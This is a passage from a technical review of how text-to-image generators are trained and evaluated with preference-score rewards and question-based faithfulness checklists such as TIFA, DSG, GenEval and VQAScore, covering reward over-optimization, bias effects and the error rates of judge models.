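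Long prompts also contain details that a voter could easily miss. One asks for a full-body portrait of a woman with two pupils in each eye, a lip ring and a tattoo of specific words. Gemini 3 Pro Image failed about 17 of the 74 checks for this prompt, including the checks for those three details. A voter who compares two such portraits for a few seconds may well choose the one with the better face.

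Gemini 3 Flash, not people, produced these faithfulness scores. In a separate test with 1,810 questions, its answers matched one human annotator's 93% of the time, but that test used easier prompts and an older generator. Google makes both Gemini and the top-scoring generator, so the scores could slightly favour that generator.

### Training on a preference score alone

*Arena-T2I Hard* also reports the results of training two open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, on one reward at a time. The training used GRPO with 10,000 ordinary prompts from the same website, and a checklist measured faithfulness on 1,000 others.

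On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 1,000 steps of training on HPSv3 raised the HPSv3 score by about 33% and lowered faithfulness by about 14%. On FLUX.1-dev, 1,250 steps of training on PickScore lowered faithfulness by 1.1%, which is small enough to count as no real change. On the 310 hard prompts, the results were mixed:

| Reward used in training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
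| No further training | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |

PickScore raised faithfulness on both generators. HPSv3 raised it on one but lowered it on Stable Diffusion, even though HPSv3 learned from the most data and its annotators were told to consider faithfulness. The penalty for drifting from the original generator does not explain the difference, because only the Stable Diffusion run had one. These results fit the idea that a preference score's effect depends on the generator, but they don't show why HPSv3 lowered faithfulness so much on Stable Diffusion.

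That run also looks like reward hacking in the wider sense. Gemini 3 Flash compared its pictures with the untrained generator's, judging both faithfulness and quality, and preferred the HPSv3-trained version only 32.9% of the time. Human votes indirectly favor the untrained generator too, though less strongly. People compared several of these models with one trained on both PickScore and a checklist. That model won 55.9% of votes against the untrained generator and 63.0% against the HPSv3-trained one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the untrained generator would win about 57% of votes against the HPSv3-trained one. The human comparison involving the HPSv3-trained model had only 189 votes, so this difference could be partly chance.

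Two other studies measured the effect with GenEval, which uses an object detector independent of any preference score. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 alone. GenEval accuracy fell from 71.56% to 62.81% on counting and from 42.25% to 34.75% on attribute binding. Scores from PickScore, ImageReward and a separate aesthetic predictor all rose during the same training, so a developer who checked only those three would have concluded that the generator had improved.

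Ba, Zhang and colleagues (*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, ICCV 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo by passing the reward's gradient back into the generator. Training on PickScore lowered accuracy on colour from 80% to 74% and on attribute binding from 55% to 48%. Training on HPSv2 or ImageReward raised binding accuracy slightly, to 57% and 59% respectively. CLIP's similarity score was by far the worst of the four rewards. The generator collapsed, and its overall GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13.

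### Lower scores for more detailed pictures

Preference scores can also be poor guides to how good an image looks. Ba and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts in more detail, then generated images from both versions. The images from the detailed prompts scored higher on the aesthetic predictor (6.780 against 6.555), but their average ImageReward score was lower (0.914 against 0.955), as was their CLIP score (0.326 against 0.340).

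The proposed explanation is that a matching score penalizes anything in the picture that the prompt does not mention. Let $I(t)$ be the amount of information in the text, $I(v)$ the amount in the picture and $I(v;t)$ the amount they share. Ba and colleagues then approximate CLIP's score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}}$$

If a picture contains 8 units of information, including all 4 units in the text, the score is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 8}$, or about 0.71. If a richer picture contains 16 units, including the same 4, the score falls to 0.5, even though the picture still shows everything the prompt asked for. This is only an analogy, since CLIP computes a cosine between learned vectors and never measures information. ImageReward and PickScore build on networks trained to match pictures with text, so they could also give richer pictures lower scores.

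The evidence is much weaker for PickScore and HPSv2 than for ImageReward. PickScore's average fell only from 22.034 to 22.012. Entering these values directly into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 50.5% chance that people would choose the plainer picture. In another test, PickScore gave a higher score to the picture from a detailed prompt than to the one users had originally chosen in 75% of pairs. But the pictures from detailed prompts also came from more advanced generators, which probably made them easier to recognize as better.

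The claim that the detailed pictures are better also rests partly on an assumption, because Ba and colleagues assigned them the top rank when building their dataset. A rewritten prompt can add objects the user didn't want or change ones they did, and a lower matching score would then be correct.

One remedy is to score content and looks separately. One model learns a content score that stops rising once a picture shows everything in the text, so extra detail doesn't lower the score. A second model scores looks from the picture alone. When ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts, a generator trained on the product of the two scores won 71.4% of comparisons with one trained on PickScore. Its overall GenEval score was 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the PickScore version.

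### Preferences about the people in a picture

A prompt leaves much of the image unspecified, and a preference score can push a generator towards particular choices. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this by keeping three fast generators fixed and adjusting only the starting noise to raise a reward. As a control, they adjusted the noise to increase fine detail, using a formula not learned from data.

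PickScore had the strongest sexualizing effect. For prompts describing ordinary scenes, such as a woman holding a phone, raising PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. The average increase was 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. Some pictures ended up showing undressing or nudity that was not in the prompts.

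Raising HPSv2 or ImageReward scores changed the apparent race of the people shown. For prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", the researchers started from noise that produced a person of a particular race. After they raised the HPSv2 score, a classifier labelled as White 86% of the people who had first appeared Black. The figure was 81% for ImageReward, 8% for PickScore and 10% for the control. The classifier relies on CLIP and may make biased errors, but the control used the same classifier, so such errors probably explain only a small part of the difference.

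The researchers then scored sets of existing pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". The reward models also tended to score men higher in occupations where most US workers are men, and women higher where most are women. This suggests the scores partly measure how typical a picture is of the data behind them.

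These percentages show which changes each score rewards, but they do not predict what training would do, because adjusting the noise is different from training the generator's weights. Faithfulness checks would often miss these changes, because a White doctor and a Black doctor both satisfy a prompt that asks only for a doctor.

### Tiny score gaps and the pairwise remedy

Wang and colleagues trace some of the damage to GRPO's normalization, which gives tiny score gaps as much weight as large ones. They call the result an "illusory advantage". The problem affects preference scores because they are often nearly equal for pictures of the same prompt. If a score slightly favours strong colours, for example, that bias can repeatedly decide which pictures training makes more likely.

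Their training runs fit this account. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising while the pictures became heavily oversaturated and collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that also gives each picture a single score, the pictures drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores varied less within each group, so the theory predicts its problems should appear sooner. They did, but two reward models are too few to establish the pattern.

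The remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. A vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of pictures in a group of $G$, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

The term in the sum is 1 if picture $x_i$ wins against picture $x_j$ and 0 otherwise. GRPO then normalizes these win rates like any other reward. With four pictures in a clear order, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

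Wang and colleagues argue that using win rates works because they vary more within a group than scores do. That cannot be the whole explanation, because normalization gives the advantages a standard deviation of 1 in either case. Four nearly identical pictures in a clear order still get advantages as large as those of four very different pictures. Win rates do limit the effect of an unusual score. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above the rest can get an advantage of up to 2.65 when scores are used. With win rates and a clear order, the top picture gets 1.53. Each win rate also averages seven comparisons, so one wrong comparison matters less.

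To separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge, the researchers converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. The table gives the results on GenEval and on UniGenBench, a benchmark of 600 prompts that they built with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge:

| Training of FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
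| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Pref-GRPO, with direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Pref-GRPO gained 5.84 points over UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench. Win rates alone account for 0.70 of those points, and the rest came with the switch to a model that compares pictures directly. Win rates had a larger effect on style, greatly reducing the pictures' drift towards darkness even when the reward model stayed the same.

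Pref-GRPO also raised accuracy on attribute binding from 42.25% to 57.25% and on counting from 71.56% to 74.06%. Reversing a random 10% of the comparisons during training lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.92. The extra computing time is moderate. With eight pictures per prompt, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. But each comparison still gives only one judgment of the whole picture, so a beautiful picture without the plate can still win.

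### The case for preference scores

Missing details may matter less to people than a checklist implies. In the human comparisons by Ba and colleagues, a generator trained on a score that rates only looks and ignores the prompt beat the original generator 70.9% of the time, while one trained on the content score beat it 56.2% of the time. The annotators had instructions to consider both content and visual appeal. But the original generator already followed simple prompts fairly well, so its looks had more room to improve than its content.

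How much a missing plate matters also depends on what the picture is for. Someone who wants an attractive background may hardly notice, while a shop that sells the cups and plate as a set cannot use the picture. A preference score averages over these users, and most of its training data does not include the picture's intended use.

Voters can also catch faults that nobody thought to put on a checklist. A picture of three red cups and a blue plate can pass every check even if one cup melts into the table. *Arena-T2I Hard* offers some indirect evidence. It replaced PickScore with a checklist about looks, covering lighting, colour and composition, and kept the checklist for faithfulness. The new generator won about 60% of comparisons on faithfulness against the version with PickScore, but narrowly lost overall, with 48.3%. The checklist version also needed roughly ten times as much computing.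 Gemini 3 Flash made these comparisons, so they only suggest what people would have chosen.

This argument is stronger for asking people than for using a score that imitates them. In the same study, the version with PickScore and a checklist beat the ImageReward-trained generator in 95.5% of human votes but only 77.5% of Gemini's comparisons. The researchers suggest that people may have reacted more strongly to visible artefacts. ImageReward was trained on human rankings, yet people overwhelmingly rejected the pictures from the generator trained with it. Ba and colleagues note that the usual preference datasets consist mostly of lower-quality pictures. These datasets may lack examples of the faults that a newer generator develops as it learns to raise a score trained on them, whereas people can judge those faults when they appear.

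## Breaking a prompt into questions about single concepts

A checklist reward scores a picture using questions that each cover one concept. A language model, the decomposer, turns the prompt into questions such as "is there a plate?" and "is the plate blue?". A vision-language model, the judge, answers them from the picture, and a program combines the answers into one number. The faithfulness scores in *Arena-T2I Hard* come from this kind of checklist. Unlike a similarity or preference score, a checklist shows which concepts a picture lacks. Its accuracy depends on the judge and on how well the questions capture the prompt.

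### How TIFA writes and answers questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, describe an early version of this method, which has five steps:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt. For "a photo of three dogs", these are "photo", "three" and "dogs".
2. GPT-3 assigns each element to one of 12 categories, such as object, colour, material or counting.
3. GPT-3 writes two questions for each element. For "three", they are "are there three dogs?", with the answer "yes", and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.
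4. Another language model, UnifiedQA, answers each question from the prompt alone. A program discards the question if this answer doesn't match GPT-3's.
5. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the picture.

The score is the share of questions that the judge answers as expected. If $N$ is the number of questions, $A_i$ the expected answer to question $i$ and $\hat{A}_i$ the judge's answer, then

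$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\hat{A}_i = A_i)$$

People checked 1,000 of the questions that passed the filter and found only 7 unreasonable. But the filter can only remove bad questions, so if GPT-3 omits the plate in the first step, no later step adds it.

Hu and colleagues compared TIFA scores with human ratings of 800 pictures from five generators. The Spearman correlation was 0.60, versus 0.33 for CLIPScore.

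Writing two questions for each element makes some errors count twice. If a picture shows two cups instead of three, the answers to "are there three cups?" and "how many cups are there?" are both wrong.

### Questions that depend on other questions

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, tried to fix this and other problems. Their method, DSG, is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on the meaning of sentences inspired it. DSG aims to have each question cover a single fact without repeating another, and to have the questions together cover everything in the prompt and nothing else. On a sample of 30 prompts, experts judged 97.5% of DSG's questions to be unique, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's.

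DSG also records which questions depend on others. Judges sometimes give contradictory answers, for example that a picture has no motorcycle and that the motorcycle is blue. The colour question only makes sense if there is a motorcycle, so DSG makes "is there a motorcycle?" its parent.

The decomposer builds the list in three steps. It breaks the prompt into short entries such as (cup), (cup, red) and (on, cup, table), turns each entry into a yes/no question, and lists each question's parents. For "three red cups and a blue plate on a wooden table", the result could be:

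| Number | Question | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there cups? | none |
| 2 | Is there a plate? | none |
| 3 | Is there a table? | none |
| 4 | Are the cups red? | 1 |
| 5 | Are there exactly three cups? | 1 |
| 6 | Is the plate blue? | 2 |
| 7 | Is the table wooden? | 3 |
| 8 | Are the cups on the table? | 1 and 3 |
| 9 | Is the plate on the table? | 2 and 3 |

An otherwise correct picture with two cups fails only question 5 and scores 8/9, or about 0.89. A picture with three cups but no plate fails question 2. The program then marks questions 6 and 9 as failed without sending them to the judge, so the score is 6/9, or about 0.67. Without this rule, a judge that answered "yes" to both would give the picture 8/9, the same score as the picture with two cups.

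Another option is to drop the dependent questions from the score. The picture without a plate would then pass six of the seven remaining questions and score 0.86. This is hard to justify, because the missing plate would lower the score barely more than a wrong number of cups would.

Cho and colleagues compared these options using a vision-language model called PaLI as the judge:

| Questions whose parent failed | Correlation with people's overall ratings | Agreement with people on single questions |
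|---|---|---|
| Count as failed | 0.571 | 73.8% |
| Drop from the score | 0.561 | 71.4% |
| Ask anyway | 0.570 | 65.2% |

The rule made almost no difference to the overall correlation but clearly improved agreement on individual questions. Part of that improvement may come from how the researchers collected the human answers, because annotators could mark a question as invalid if its object was missing, which is close to the rule.

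The evidence that DSG's questions are better than TIFA's is also mixed. With PaLI as the judge, DSG's correlation with human ratings was 0.571 and TIFA's was 0.431. With InstructBLIP as the judge, TIFA's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.460 against 0.442.

TIFA's correlation with human ratings depends heavily on which ratings are used. With mPLUG as the judge, the correlation was 0.60 in the original test but only 0.352 when Cho and colleagues collected new ratings for TIFA's 160 test prompts. Correlations from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the prompts and generators are the same.

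### Object–attribute questions and object detectors

B-VQA, a score from *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), measures attribute binding with fewer questions. It uses the vision-language model BLIP to answer one question about each object together with its attribute. For "a green bench and a red car", the questions are "a green bench?" and "a red car?". The score is the product of the probabilities that BLIP gives to "yes". If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.72.

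Keeping the object and attribute together avoids the need for dependencies between questions, because if the car is missing, the answer to "a red car?" is no. But a low probability doesn't show whether the car is missing or has the wrong colour, which is why DSG asks about the object and attribute separately. B-VQA also has no questions about relations, so it would not detect that the plate was leaning against a table leg.

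GenEval uses an object detector instead of a general question-answering model. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, created its 553 prompts by filling in templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object] and a [colour] [object]". The program therefore knows which concepts to check without needing a decomposer. It checks each picture as follows:

- **Objects:** The detector draws a box and an outline around each object it recognizes. It must find every type of object in the prompt, with a confidence of at least 0.3.
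- **Number:** The program counts the boxes and requires the exact number in the prompt. It raises the confidence threshold to 0.9 here, because the detector often finds too many objects when several are of the same type.
- **Position:** The program compares the centres of the two boxes. They must be a minimum distance apart before one object counts as being left of, right of, above or below the other.
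- **Colour:** The program cuts out each object, replaces its background with grey and has CLIP choose the best-fitting colour from a fixed list.

CLIP's weakness at attribute binding matters little here because the detector has already separated the objects. Ghosh and colleagues found that cropping and masking greatly improved the colour check.

A picture passes only if all its checks succeed. In the original tests, the result agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, not far below the 88% of the time that annotators agreed with each other.

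GenEval's prompts are limited to 80 types of object, numbers from two to four, and four positions. It cannot check the example prompt because its object types include cups but not plates, and none of its templates combines a number with a colour.

### One question about the whole prompt

VQAScore uses a vision-language model but no decomposer. Lin, Pathak and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024). For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$, it is the probability of a "yes" to one question about the whole prompt:

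$$\text{VQAScore}(x, c) = P(\text{"yes"} \mid x,\ \text{"Does this figure show } c\text{?"})$$

This is a holistic score, since a value of 0.3 doesn't show whether the plate is missing or the table is plastic. Unlike CLIPScore, though, it comes from a model that processes the picture and prompt together. It also needs only one answer per picture, whereas TIFA uses an average of about six questions per prompt.

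The same research group built GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts that test attributes, relations, counting, comparison and negation. In their tests, VQAScore agreed with human ratings much better than CLIPScore did. Using VQAScore to choose the best of three to nine pictures for each prompt raised human ratings two to three times as much as using PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward.

These results come from the group that proposed the score, but independent comparisons also favour VQAScore over CLIPScore. They are less clear about whether one question is better than many. Kasaei and colleagues report these Spearman correlations with human ratings:

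| Score | Colour | Texture | Position | Number | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.678 | 0.701 | 0.533 | 0.473 | 0.638 |
| TIFA | 0.684 | 0.423 | 0.311 | 0.526 | 0.519 |
| DSG | 0.599 | 0.628 | 0.328 | 0.469 | 0.411 |
| B-VQA | 0.610 | 0.690 | 0.255 | 0.444 | 0.372 |
| ImageReward | 0.580 | 0.734 | 0.394 | 0.484 | 0.424 |

VQAScore clearly leads on position and complex prompts, even though splitting the prompt should help most with complex prompts. TIFA does best on number. ImageReward, a preference score, beats DSG in every column except colour.

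The table doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition, because the scores also use different vision-language models. In tests by Cho and colleagues, DSG's correlation ranged from 0.442 to 0.571 when only the vision-language model changed. A fair test would give the same model both the whole prompt and the separate questions. The results do show that splitting a prompt doesn't guarantee a better score.

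### Turning the answers into one score

TIFA and DSG score a picture by the fraction of questions it passes, while GenEval uses an all-or-nothing score. Both pictures in the cups example would score 0 under GenEval's rule. An all-or-nothing score is reasonable for measuring how often a generator gets everything right, but if it were used as a training reward, the generator would learn nothing from a GRPO group in which every picture fails at least one check.

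Yes/no answers also hide how sure the judge is. A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 produce the same answer. Soft-TIFA, the score used with the newer benchmark GenEval 2, keeps the probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability of the correct answer to question $i$, the arithmetic and geometric means over $n$ questions are

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

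The table compares the methods for three pictures of the cups and plate. An answer counts as passed if its probability is above 0.5.

| Probabilities for the nine questions | Fraction passed | All-or-nothing | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| All at 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| All at 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

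The arithmetic mean ranks the first picture above the second, although the first almost certainly has an error and the second probably satisfies every question. The geometric mean reverses this order, and *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses it as the main measure of faithfulness on GenEval 2.

The two means also differ in how much they reward improving each concept. A small increase in any $p_i$ raises the arithmetic mean by $1/n$ times that increase. For the geometric mean, the factor is $\text{GM}/(n p_i)$, which is larger when $p_i$ is small. In the first picture, a small improvement to the concept at 0.10 raises the geometric mean 9.5 times as much as the same improvement to one at 0.95.

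This makes the geometric mean more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose an image gets all nine concepts right, but the judge scores eight of them 0.95 and wrongly scores the ninth 0.01. The arithmetic mean falls from 0.95 to 0.85, while the geometric mean falls to 0.57.

B-VQA's product ranks pictures for the same prompt in the same order as the geometric mean, because the geometric mean is the $n$th root of the product. The product is hard to compare between prompts because it shrinks as questions are added. With 30 questions at 0.95 each, it is only 0.21. The product would equal the probability that every answer is right if the answers were independent, but they rarely are. For example, a picture without a plate usually fails several questions at once.

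Kasaei and colleagues also point out that most scores from question-based methods lie close to 1, which makes it difficult to separate good pictures from slightly better ones. A longer or harder list of questions can reduce this problem, but averaging the same answers differently does little if the judge assigns high confidence to all of them.

### Prompts that do not divide into separate facts

All these ways of combining answers assume that the prompt divides into independent facts, that the list of questions is complete, and that the weights reflect what matters. Most methods weight every question equally. These assumptions are fairly safe for a prompt like "three cups and a plate", but at least one of them is false for many prompts.

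For the negated prompt "a table without a red cup", a decomposer has to keep the object and its colour in one question, "is there a red cup?" If it split them into "is there a cup?" and "is the cup red?", with "no" as the correct answer to both, it would penalize a picture with a blue cup, although the picture satisfies the prompt.

Dependencies can also give the wrong result. If the prompt asks for no red cup, a picture with no cup is correct, but DSG's rule marks every question about the missing cup's colour as failed. A decomposer can avoid both errors by asking "is the table free of red cups?", though this question is less atomic than DSG's rules require.

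Style causes a different problem, because people may not agree on the right answer, and splitting the prompt into smaller questions doesn't fix that. In an example from Cho and colleagues, people disagreed with the judge and with one another about whether a picture was "highly detailed". Some questions about style also require specialist knowledge, such as whether a picture looks like the work of the animation company Studio Ghibli. PaLI's answers matched people's on 84% of questions about colour but only 21% of those about style.

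Metaphor is harder still, because some of its words name things that the image should not contain. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, give the example "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up". A faithful picture shows an island with that shape. A decomposer that turns every noun into an object produces the question "is there a dragon?", so a picture that wrongly shows a real dragon gains a point.

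Ma and colleagues collected 1,930 figurative prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic, and tested five generators on 193 of them. For each picture, GPT-5.5 answered four questions:

- Is the intended subject still there?
- Does the picture avoid showing the comparison as an object?
- Is the scene coherent?
- Does the picture convey the figurative meaning?

Each answer earned 0 to 3 points, and a weighted average gave a score out of 100, called V-Score. More than 70% of pictures got full marks for the subject, the scene and the meaning. Only 33.6% got full marks for avoiding the literal object, and 57.9% got 0 or 1 point for this.

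The researchers then tested a TIFA-style checklist on 200 pictures for 40 of these prompts. GPT-5.5 wrote five questions for each prompt without being told which words were figurative. The five generators averaged between 92.0 and 98.5 out of 100, and 168 of the 200 pictures got full marks. The checklist score had almost no correlation with V-Score (Spearman −0.042).

The high scores show the problem more clearly than the correlation does, because 84% of the pictures have the same score, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The changes in ranking are also weak evidence. GPT-Image-2 came first on the checklist and fourth on V-Score, but the top four generators' V-Scores were within 2.3 points of one another.

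These results count against the assumption that a picture should show everything the prompt mentions, but not against asking questions in general, since V-Score is itself a list of questions. A better decomposer could probably fix much of the problem. In another experiment, a language model identified the comparison from the prompt alone and added instructions not to draw it literally, and the generators' average V-Score rose from 78.7 to 86.6. A decomposer could use the same information to ask whether the island looks like a dragon instead of whether there is a dragon.

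### What the list leaves out

The nine questions about the cups and plate don't check the number of plates, so a picture with three red cups and five blue plates would score 9/9. A tenth question, "is there exactly one plate?", would detect the error. A decomposer can easily miss this detail because only the word "a" in "a blue plate" implies the number.

Other additions are harder to cover. A dog on the table would not affect any of the nine answers, and no reasonable list could include a question for every object that should be absent. *Arena-T2I Hard* instructs its decomposer to ask only about what the prompt mentions or implies. This prevents invented requirements, but it also means that most additions do not lower the score.

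People sometimes treat additions as errors. One prompt used by Cho and colleagues asked for a sign with the words "no dogs". When asked whether the sign in the picture said this, PaLI answered yes, but people answered no because they took the question to mean that the sign should say only those words.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* shows that a checklist can miss a large change. The researchers trained generators using a vision-language model that found errors and rewrote the prompt to correct them. They told this model to add warm sunset light to every rewritten scene. With two existing training methods, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures that had a sunset rose from 2.2% to over 80%. The checklist had no questions about lighting, so the researchers measured the sunsets separately.

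This separate check worked because the researchers knew what to look for. Even without the instruction, 59% to 74% of the prompt-rewriting model's revisions added settings or lighting that users hadn't requested.

But a rule against all additions would be too strict, because every picture needs some lighting and background, and most prompts leave these to the generator. Many users would accept the blue plate either on a bare table or beside a vase. Whether an addition is an error depends on what the user would object to, which the prompt often doesn't specify.

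### How much the score depends on the decomposer

Two decomposers can write quite different questions for the same prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* tested how much this matters by replacing its usual decomposer, Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.4. The same judge scored the same pictures from 11 generators. The comparison covers the 243 prompts for which both lists of questions could be scored.

The ranking hardly changed. The correlation between the generators' two sets of average scores was 0.991, and no generator moved by more than one place. The scores were 0.05 to 0.09 lower with GPT-5.4's questions. Gemini 3 Pro Image, for example, fell from 0.866 to 0.802 and Grok Imagine from 0.850 to 0.803, which put Grok Imagine narrowly ahead.

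The researchers attribute the lower scores to GPT-5.4's longer lists, which averaged about 43 questions. But length alone doesn't lower the fraction passed. A picture that passes 8 of 9 questions on one list and 16 of 18 on a longer one scores 0.89 on both. The additional questions must have been harder on average, perhaps because they covered smaller details. It is also unclear how much longer GPT-5.4's lists were than Gemini's, because the paper gives Gemini's average as about 10 questions in this comparison but 30.8 elsewhere.

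Agreement was much weaker within individual prompts. Across the 11 pictures for each prompt, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.67. Differences between the lists largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so either decomposer is suitable for ranking generators in a benchmark. The choice of decomposer could matter much more in GRPO training, because the reward has to rank a small group of pictures for a single prompt.

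### How dependencies change the weights

Even when every question has the same weight, some errors lower the score more than others. In the cups example, a picture without the plate fails three questions and scores 6/9. A picture without the table fails four (the table's presence, its material, the position of the cups and the position of the plate) and scores 5/9, although a user may care more about the plate.

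Giving objects some extra weight matches how people judged pictures in the TIFA study. Hu and colleagues told their annotators that objects mattered more than attributes and relations, and that a missing object's attributes counted as missing too. Dependencies have a similar effect, but the penalty grows with the number of details about the object in the prompt. If the user had asked for "a round, glossy, chipped blue plate", leaving out the plate would fail six of twelve questions instead of three of nine.

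The prompt may describe the plate at greater length because it matters to the user, or only because it is easier to describe. Style often gets too little weight. If the prompt also asked for a watercolour, the list might add only one question about it, and a photograph with everything else right would score 9/10.

The effect can be large for real prompts. The training prompts in *Arena-T2I Hard* average 18.5 faithfulness questions each, and within each prompt, the question with the most direct dependents has 6.3 of them on average. Failing that question therefore typically removes more than a third of the available score. In the most extreme prompt, 52 questions depend directly on a single one, so a wrong "no" from the judge on whether an object is present would fail all 52.

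## How often the checking models answer wrongly

A checklist score can be wrong because the decomposer produced a bad question, the judge answered a good question wrongly, or the picture is ambiguous. For example, if two cups are fully visible and only a handle shows behind a plate, people could reasonably answer "are there three cups?" either way, but scoring requires counting one of those answers as a fault.

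Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, measured how often a list of checks is incomplete. Their system turns a prompt into a fixed list, then generates and edits pictures until one passes. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the lists with the prompts and rated 97.6% of them complete for GenEval 2, but only 73.5% for DrawBench, a set of 200 natural-language prompts. Even a perfect judge using these lists could not have scored about a quarter of those prompts correctly. The omissions on DrawBench mostly concerned pose, style, roles and composition. EPIC allows only certain types of check, so a decomposer without this restriction may omit less.

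### Agreement with a person on single questions

*Arena-T2I Hard* provides the most useful test of how accurately judges answer good questions. The researchers took 100 prompts from real users, made one picture for each with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and had a human annotator answer all 1,810 checklist questions. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the annotator 93.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%. They chose Qwen3.5-27B as the training judge because it was easier to run at scale.

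These rates are less impressive than they look, because the annotator answered "yes" to 1,268 of the questions, and a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed 70% of the time. The annotator answered "no" to 505 questions, and the two judges detected only 81% to 85% of these faults, missing between 76 and 96 in 100 pictures.

The reliability of a "no" also depends on the generator. A judge that accepts 97% of correct details and catches 83% of faults would agree with people about 93% of the time on this test, and roughly 8% of the faults it reports would be false alarms. If a better generator gets 95% of the details right, the same judge would report about 42 real faults and 29 false ones per 1,000 questions. About 40% of its reported faults would then be false alarms, even though its agreement with people would rise to 96%.

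With a single annotator, nobody can separate the judge's mistakes from the annotator's. GenEval's annotators agreed with one another only 88% of the time, so some of the 7% to 8% disagreement here probably reflects human error or ambiguous pictures.

### From one question to a whole checklist

The prompts in this test have about 18 questions each. If a judge were right 92% of the time and its errors were independent, the chance of a checklist with no errors would be

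$$0.92^{18} \approx 0.22$$

The average checklist would contain 1.4 errors, but errors are not independent, because many questions depend on the same object or part of the picture.

One example from *Arena-T2I Hard* shows how wrong answers cluster. The prompt describes the Hindu god Vishnu with eight arms, sitting on a throne under a peepal tree, and has 33 questions. When Gemini 3 Flash received all the questions at once, it answered that there was no peepal tree, which automatically failed the questions about the tree's leaves, its bark and the sunlight through it. When it received the questions one at a time, it answered that the tree was there. It also answered that four arms extended from the left shoulder and four from the right, but that Vishnu did not have exactly eight arms.

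Clustering leaves the average number of errors unchanged but concentrates them in fewer pictures. As a result, more than 22% of checklists probably have no errors, while others have several.

### Bias towards "yes"

A judge has a yes-bias if it answers "yes" more often than it should. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures this as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions for which "yes" is correct. Its tests use pairs of nearly identical prompts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right, but never both in a pair.

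In the *Arena-T2I Hard* test, the two stronger judges' share of "yes" answers was within about 2 percentage points of the annotator's, while Qwen3-VL-32B's share was about 11 points above the annotator's. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 99% of the correct details but caught only 49% of the faults. For the Vishnu picture, it accepted several details about what each hand held that the annotator and the stronger judges rejected.

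This bias inflates checklist scores because "yes" is almost always the answer that earns credit. The judge's instructions in *Arena-T2I Hard* also include the original prompt, which could make the bias worse by suggesting what the picture should show. The researchers did not test this.

A checker can also be too strict. EPIC mostly uses an object detector, a depth model and an image-text similarity model, and falls back on a vision-language model for a few kinds of check. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 1,000 of its decisions. Mun and colleagues report that when EPIC marked a requirement as satisfied, it was right 91.7% of the time, but it recognized only 61.8% of the requirements that the pictures satisfied. For actions and roles, such as who is chasing whom, that share was 36.7%.

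Replacing these tools with Qwen3-VL-32B made EPIC stop after about 6 generation or editing runs per prompt instead of 14. The final pictures' GenEval 2 score fell from 71.5 to 63.7 and their counting score fell from 85.0 to 78.0, although their attribute score rose slightly, from 92.2 to 93.7. These results are consistent with Qwen3-VL-32B accepting faulty pictures too readily, especially those with the wrong number of objects.

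### Counting and reliance on what is typical

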